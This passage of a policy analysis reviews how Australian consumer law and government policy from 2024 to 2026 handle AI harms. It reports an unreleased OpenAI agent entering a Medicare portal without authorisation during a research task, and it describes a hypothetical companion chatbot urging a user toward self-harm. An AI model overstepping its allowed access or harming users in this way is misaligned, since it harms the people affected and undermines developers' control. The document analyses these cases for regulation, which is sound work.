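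An amendment would help only with products covered by the new wording. Treasury's glossary gives an online chatbot that answers customers' questions as an example of a service. People use most popular AI chatbots in much the same way, by connecting to a model on the company's computers. A narrow amendment could therefore clarify the status of a smart fridge but not of these chatbots.

CHOICE and its partners also wanted guarantees specific to software, including a right to security and software updates. The Productivity Commission had recommended software guarantees in its right to repair inquiry. Treasury said detailed consideration of new guarantees for all software was beyond the scope of its review. It pointed instead to the Cyber Security Act 2024, which lets a minister set security standards for smart devices and require manufacturers to state how long they will support them.

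That covers only part of the request. If a company retires the model behind an AI assistant and the assistant gets much worse, the buyer has to argue that it was not of acceptable quality or not fit for purpose, with no specific rule about updates to rely on. Oddly, Treasury found the guarantees well adapted to AI but did not examine in detail whether software needed additional ones.

### Manufacturers and later updates

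One company might train an AI model, a second adapt it and a third sell the finished product. CHOICE wanted customers to have to deal with only one of them. The ACL already mostly allows this for refunds. Treasury explained that the seller has to provide the remedy, and can then recover the cost from the manufacturer if the manufacturer was at fault.

Injury claims, by contrast, are made against the manufacturer. The Australian Consumer Law's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who "grows, extracts, produces, processes or assembles goods", which suits a farm or factory better than a company that adapts somebody else's AI model. Treasury suggested mentioning digital products in this definition too.

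This would be useful but would not settle how to divide responsibility between the companies. The maker of a component has a defence if the defect is due only to the design of the finished product. A large model developer could use this defence to blame a small company that had adapted its model, and the small company might not be able to pay. CHOICE wanted its general safety provision to apply to the whole AI supply chain, which would give the developer a duty of its own.

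Treasury came closest to agreeing with CHOICE on products that change after sale. At present, a manufacturer has a defence if the safety defect did not exist when it supplied the product. This makes sense for a toaster, but the manufacturer of a smart fridge might send out a software update years later that makes the fridge dangerous, then argue that it was safe when supplied. Treasury suggested that the defence could depend instead on when the manufacturer gives up control of the product, though it said only that this change may be warranted. The change would be an improvement, particularly for AI products, because a company can replace the model behind one overnight.

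Some submitters also worried that AI companies might use the "state-of-the-art" defence to avoid liability for outputs they had not predicted. This defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time of supply. Treasury replied that the manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough to establish the defence. This seems right, because chatbots are well known to sometimes give dangerous advice, and a developer would struggle to show that nobody could have discovered the problem.

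### Proof and enforcement

A customer who wants a refund has to show that a product malfunctioned, but not why. A customer who wants compensation for harm also has to show that the malfunction caused the harm, but the evidence may be inside a model that the company treats as a trade secret.

CHOICE supported a presumption of causality like the one in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive. If a business failed in its duty of care, the court would presume that its AI had caused the harm unless the business proved otherwise. This argument appears in the body of the joint submission but not in the ten recommendations.

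Treasury found insufficient evidence that Australia needed such a presumption, and noted that claimants have long had to prove causation. It also said that detailed consideration of the burden of proof was outside the scope of the review. It was therefore unlikely to find enough evidence for a change.

The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed directive CHOICE had used as a model. But the EU has also revised its product liability law for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The new rules give injured people better access to information and let courts presume in some circumstances that a product was defective. Treasury mentioned these rules only briefly, but they weaken its finding that Australians have similar protection to Europeans. Australians still have some advantages, such as consumer guarantees that can last longer than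 the EU's usual two years.

Many people struggle to get a remedy even for ordinary products. Treasury cited the 2023 Australian Consumer Survey, which found that 31% of people who had recently had a problem and taken action had not yet resolved it. A third of the others were dissatisfied with the result, so fewer than half were happy with the outcome. Only 23% of consumers had resolved their problem directly with the business. This is good evidence that having a legal right often isn't enough to get a remedy, although the survey was not about AI and does not show how many of the complaints were justified.

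CHOICE wanted penalties for breached guarantees because a business that wrongly refuses a refund currently takes little risk. The ACCC cannot penalise it for the refusal alone, and few customers will go to a tribunal over a $200 gadget. The six groups wanted the ACCC to be able to take these businesses to court. They added that the ACCC can make companies disclose information about their algorithms in larger investigations, which would help customers who cannot get that evidence themselves.

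Treasury was already consulting separately on such penalties. It expected them to encourage businesses to settle complaints and to lead to court decisions that would clarify the law. Its finding on the ACCC's powers was only that AI gave no special reason to change them, while the government was considering a significant change for all products.

Some submitters wanted the ACCC to have takedown powers like those of the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. Treasury thought the ACCC's existing powers, including court injunctions and public warnings, were adequate. But it did not discuss whether the ACCC had enough money to use them, the subject of one of CHOICE's ten recommendations.

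### Companion chatbots and the general safety provision

Treasury did not answer CHOICE's request for a general safety provision. CHOICE wanted something like the UK's General Product Safety Regulations, which require producers and distributors to supply only safe products. Under those regulations, a product is safe if it poses no risk in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, or only the minimum risk compatible with that use. Treasury described the UK rules and called product safety law in the two countries "substantially similar". It did not mention that Australia has no such general duty, or consider whether to introduce one.

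Suppose a lonely man pays a monthly fee for a companion chatbot. Over several months, the chatbot encourages him to avoid his family and harm himself, and he becomes seriously unwell.

He would first have to show that he had bought a good. The app on his phone is software, which helps his case, but the model that produced the messages runs on the company's computers. If a court decided that the app and model together were a service, he could not use the product liability rules. He could still argue that the company had failed to provide the service with due care and skill. The High Court allowed damages for distress over a breach of the consumer guarantees in a 2020 case, but that case was about a disappointing holiday, and its facts were very different from those of a chatbot encouraging self-harm.

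If the chatbot counts as a good, the court would ask whether it was as safe as people are generally entitled to expect. It would look at the marketing, the warnings and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. The man would have a fairly strong case if the company had advertised the chatbot as emotional support for lonely people. But he would also have to prove that the chatbot caused his illness, which could be difficult if he had been depressed before.

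His injury might not count either. The Competition and Consumer Act excludes mental harm from "personal injury" unless it is a recognised psychiatric illness. A diagnosis of major depression would probably be enough, but severe distress or emotional dependence might not be. Treasury suggested that courts might allow claims for less serious mental harm, because they have interpreted loss and damage broadly elsewhere in the ACL. Its direct support was a 2014 law journal article, and it acknowledged that the product liability rules had not yet been applied to psychological harm.

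A recall would protect other users, and the minister can order one if a good may cause injury. But Australia had never had a recall because of a risk of psychological injury, and Treasury expected compulsory recalls to be practical only in the most serious cases. The ACCC could instead ask a court for an injunction, but only if the company was breaking the ACL or about to. Treasury conceded that a risk to people's wellbeing does not necessarily mean a company has broken the law.

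A general safety provision would fix that last problem. Supplying an unsafe chatbot would itself be illegal, so the ACCC could seek an injunction or penalties before anyone was hurt and without proving that the chatbot had caused a particular person's illness. This is a much stronger argument for the provision than the general claim that AI is new and risky.

But copying the UK's rules would not be enough. CHOICE's own submission cited a 2021 British government study that found it unclear whether those rules covered software. An Australian version would have to cover software, online services and psychological harm. It would also need a workable test of when a conversation is unsafe. CHOICE asked for a clear definition of "safe" but did not propose one.

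Treasury thought some of this protection could come from a "digital duty of care", which would require online platforms to take active steps to prevent harm. That could suit a companion chatbot better than product safety law, because the duty would not depend on whether the chatbot counted as a "good". Telecompaper's *Australian government outlines AI consumer safety priorities* reported that the duty was still only a plan in 2026.

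The ACCC has since moved closer to CHOICE's position. In September 2026, replying to a CHOICE complaint about dangerous products on online marketplaces, it supported exploring new general safety protections, according to Rijo (2026), in *ACCC declines to probe marketplace sellers CHOICE flagged in complaint*. Its reply concerned consumer goods, however, so the man with the companion chatbot might still have to prove that what he bought was a good.

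## What the government decided, 2025 to 2026

While Treasury was reviewing consumer law, the Productivity Commission argued more broadly for relying on existing law. Treasurer Jim Chalmers had asked the Commission in December 2024 to find reforms that would raise productivity, including in data and digital technology. Its interim report, in August 2025, called for pausing all work on the guardrails, according to Allens' *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). The government dropped the guardrails in December 2025, but in November 2026 it promised mandatory rules for only the companies behind the most advanced models.

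### The Productivity Commission's argument

The Productivity Commission set out its full case in its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). It thought AI would probably raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade, though it said this was very uncertain. It worried that economy-wide AI rules would create uncertainty and stifle innovation. The 4.3% estimates the gain from AI as a whole, so it does not measure what the guardrails would have cost.

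As in 2024, the commission wanted ministers to try existing law first. It now proposed that each regulator start with a "gap analysis" of its own field. Regulators would ask whether a use of AI makes serious harm more likely, who can influence that risk, and whether existing rules would deal with it if improved or enforced. Any new law should apply to all technologies if possible. AI-specific law would be a last resort, and the commission put both the guardrails and the EU's AI Act in that category.

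The commission argued most persuasively that laws should not single out a technology. If Parliament banned discriminatory recruitment software, an employer who rejected the same applicants without software would not be covered, and other employers might avoid software that was fairer than their managers. An ordinary discrimination law covers decisions made by software or by managers, and it will still apply when the software changes.

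But the commission accepted that this approach sometimes fails. It gave the example of cars, which must meet Australian design rules before anyone can import them. CHOICE had made much the same point about medicines and aircraft. Both agreed that some products need rules before sale, but they disagreed about whether AI was one of them and how much evidence the government needed before acting.

The commission also looked at AI laws in the 38 OECD countries and found no consensus for Australia to follow. Countries with no AI-specific law accounted for 49% of the group's GDP, those with narrow laws for 16% and those with broad laws for 35%. This weakens CHOICE's warning that Australia was falling behind, but GDP shares give a lot of weight to the United States. Of the 38 countries, 23 had broad laws, although 22 of those were EU members covered by the same Act.

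The commission's model for a gap analysis was a review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, the medicines and medical devices regulator. That review found the regulator's legislation largely appropriate for AI, but many of its findings called for further review. Treasury had also put the burden of proof and new guarantees for software outside the scope of its consumer law review. If every agency defers or excludes the hardest questions, the government could end up with reviews that found few gaps because they didn't examine those questions. The commission did press the government to finish the reviews urgently, publish them and act on them.

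The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* agreed that gap analyses were important, but argued that waiting for them before introducing guardrails could expose people to significant harm. This is a good argument against an open-ended pause, but a weaker one against the commission's point about duplication, because a bank would have to follow the guardrails as well as credit, privacy and discrimination laws that might already cover the same harm.

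The commission's position was closer to CHOICE's on privacy. It wanted to replace the privacy principles, over time, with a single duty to handle personal information fairly and reasonably. Under that duty, a shop that scanned every customer's face would have to consider whether the scanning was necessary, proportionate and transparent. CHOICE's general safety provision and ban on unfair trading are similarly broad duties, so the commission's reasoning counts against an AI Act but not against much of what CHOICE wanted in consumer law.

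### The National AI Plan

The commission published its final report on 19 December 2025, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into harnessing data and digital technologies*. The government had already adopted a similar policy in its National AI Plan of 2 December.

The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, made existing laws the foundation for dealing with AI and left each regulator responsible for its own field. The government said this approach was flexible, used regulators' expertise and gave businesses certainty. The chapter does not mention the guardrails, but the Productivity Commission described the plan as a move away from them and welcomed it.

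In September 2024, DISR had called the regulatory system unfit for the distinct risks of AI. Fifteen months later, the government called Australia's legal frameworks "strong". For consumer law, it could cite Treasury's review, and it promised to consult the states on the minor clarifications Treasury had suggested. But it did not answer DISR's argument that existing laws often apply to the business using an AI system but not to the company that built it.

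The plan did create a new body, the AI Safety Institute, to test AI models and monitor the harm they cause. The institute would study "upstream" risks, which come from a model's capabilities and training, and "downstream" harms to people who encounter the finished system. It would advise ministers and regulators, who would decide what to do. The plan gave the institute no power to make a developer fix a dangerous model.

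The government offered businesses voluntary guidance with six recommended practices. CHOICE had rejected this kind of self-regulation. The government also said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed.

As of April 2026, the Australian Government still planned to protect people by continuing to review and adapt existing laws, according to its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026).

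### Data centres and consumer priorities

The government started to change course in July 2026, at first mainly on infrastructure. On 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese set up an Office of AI in his department and promised legally binding Australian Standards for AI. According to the Australian Government's *AI in Australia's interests*, large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. The government also promised that artists would control whether companies trained AI on their work. It expected to legislate the standards in early 2027.

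These standards had little to do with consumer protection, but five days later ministers released the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. In it, they promised to legislate a digital duty of care, consult on a second round of privacy reform, and look at consumer law on "surveillance pricing" and "agentic commerce". The other two priorities were workplace safety and automated decisions by federal agencies.

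Surveillance pricing means setting a customer's price using what the business knows about them. CHOICE's example of Tinder charging older people more is close to this. Andrew Leigh, who nine months earlier had said consumer law needed only minor tweaks, was now responsible for examining options to change it. The commitment is modest, but it suggests the government no longer thought Treasury's review had settled the matter.

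Agentic commerce means letting an AI agent shop for you. Suppose you ask an agent to book a refundable flight and it buys a non-refundable one. If the airline described the ticket accurately, it probably hasn't misled anyone. You might have a claim against the agent's supplier for failing to use due care and skill, but you would have to show that the mistake was more than an occasional error that the supplier had warned you about. Existing law therefore covers this situation, but it would be hard to use over a $300 ticket.

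The duty of care has moved fastest. The government said it would require AI companies to build in safety and deal with potential harm before it happens. By November 2026, the House of Representatives had amended a duty of care bill and a Senate committee had examined it. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) discusses provisions on seriously harmful material and conduct, protections for children, risk assessments, and complaint and dispute processes. How much the final law helps users of companion chatbots will depend on which chatbots it covers and whether the harm counts as serious.

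A privacy reform that Parliament passed in 2024 takes effect on 10 December 2026, according to *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026). Organisations will have to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. Customers who read the policy will get some of the transparency CHOICE wanted, but the reform gives them no right to refuse the automated decision. The larger privacy changes are still at the consultation stage.

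The unfair trading ban is the government decision that most closely matches one of CHOICE's requests. Ministers' decision to examine surveillance pricing separately suggests they may not have been confident that the ban would stop unfair personalised prices.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public government website, and took information without authorisation. OpenAI had given an unreleased model a research task on the internet, and the model did things OpenAI had not intended. The company did not tell the government until September. It apologised for the breach and its slow response.

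Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) that it was unclear whether OpenAI had broken any Australian law.

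On 24 September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) began a rapid review. Its *Terms of Reference* required officials to consider what AI companies should report, how they should cooperate during an incident, and whether existing offences and penalties were enough to deter incidents.

A joint parliamentary committee examining AI, set up in August, wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice. It wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory incident reporting. The Queenslander's *‘Political’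 concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported accusations that the government had vetted the letter.

On 10 November, Albanese announced a new regulator with power to enforce "significant penalties" against frontier AI companies. By the government's definition, ABC News reported, "frontier AI" covers only the most advanced models of the day. Companies that want to operate in Australia would have to:

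- let independent evaluators test their models
- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks
- tell the government quickly about incidents, including misaligned behaviour

The AI Safety Institute would do the testing, a much bigger job than the plan had given it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people who could do it. The institute is independent of AI companies, but it sits inside DISR, the department responsible for industry policy, so its findings will be more credible if it can publish them without a minister's approval.

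Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that Albanese also accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations. One is a possible "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors could then avoid the difficult question in the Medicare case of whether anyone at OpenAI intended the breach.

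None of this is law yet. The government expects to legislate in early 2027 and has not said how large the penalties will be. Under several recommendations, officials would only have to "consider" a change. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that the published review created no reporting duty and set no start date.

Albanese exaggerated when he called Australia a "first mover". California had already passed a law on frontier AI in 2025, and EU duties on developers of general-purpose models had applied since August that year.

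The breach complicates both sides' positions in the earlier debate. It exposed a possible gap in the law, as CHOICE had warned could happen with general-purpose models. But officials then examined the specific problem and ministers proposed a narrow law to fix it, which is much like the Productivity Commission's method. That approach worked tolerably well here because the damage was minor, but it would look much worse if the first serious incident had shut down hospitals.

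The parliamentary committee released its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. They ranged from copyright payments to a safety regulator. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reported that the committee also supported training frontier models in Australia, with conditions on the companies involved and some computing capacity reserved for domestic use.

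### What became of CHOICE's requests

| CHOICE's request | Status | Government decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act with guardrails for all high-risk AI | Rejected | Dropped in December 2025 in favour of existing law |
| Guardrails for all general-purpose AI | Promised in part | Duties for frontier companies only |
| AI Commissioner | Promised in part | Regulator for frontier companies, with legislation expected in early 2027 |
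| Ban on facial recognition, social scoring and manipulative AI | No commitment | Not in the National AI Plan's safety chapter or the July 2026 priorities |
| Digital ombudsman | No commitment | Not in the July 2026 priorities |
| Privacy reform | Enacted in part | Automated decision rules start on 10 December 2026; further reform under study |
| Ban on unfair trading | Promised | Bill introduced in April 2026 |
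| General safety provision | No commitment | Not in Treasury's findings or the July 2026 priorities |

Ministers presented the November regulator as a response to the OpenAI breach. Like CHOICE's AI Commissioner, it would be a specialist body that enforces rules before harm occurs and could penalise developers directly. ASIC had preferred to leave the guardrails with existing regulators, but the government has decided otherwise for frontier models.

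The biggest difference between CHOICE's Commissioner and the new regulator is which businesses they cover. The Commissioner would have supervised any business that developed or used high-risk AI, including shops, lenders and employers, while the new regulator would cover only a small number of frontier companies. It would not cover a hardware chain that put an inaccurate facial recognition system in every store, because such a system does not need a frontier model.

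If "frontier AI" means only the most advanced models, a model might drop out of the regime when a better one appears, even though it is as dangerous as before and many more people are using it. DISR's earlier idea of a fixed computing threshold was crude, but a model that crossed it would have stayed covered.

The two regulators would also respond to different problems. Under CHOICE's plan, using AI to decide who gets a loan would itself have triggered duties, because a wrong decision could harm the applicant. The November duties depend on how advanced the model is, and ministers have emphasised incidents involving cyber breaches and misaligned behaviour. A lending model that does what the bank wants but unfairly rejects older applicants is not misaligned in that sense.

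The announced regime would not compensate anyone. The regulator could penalise a company, but the government has announced no process for deciding customers' complaints. The Commissioner that CHOICE proposed would not have decided complaints or compensated people on its own either, which is why CHOICE also asked for a digital ombudsman and, in 2023, a right to compensation. For now, a person harmed by a frontier model would still have to rely on consumer, privacy or discrimination law. The new regime might help them by producing evidence of what the model had done, but only if the legislation lets them see the incident reports and test results.
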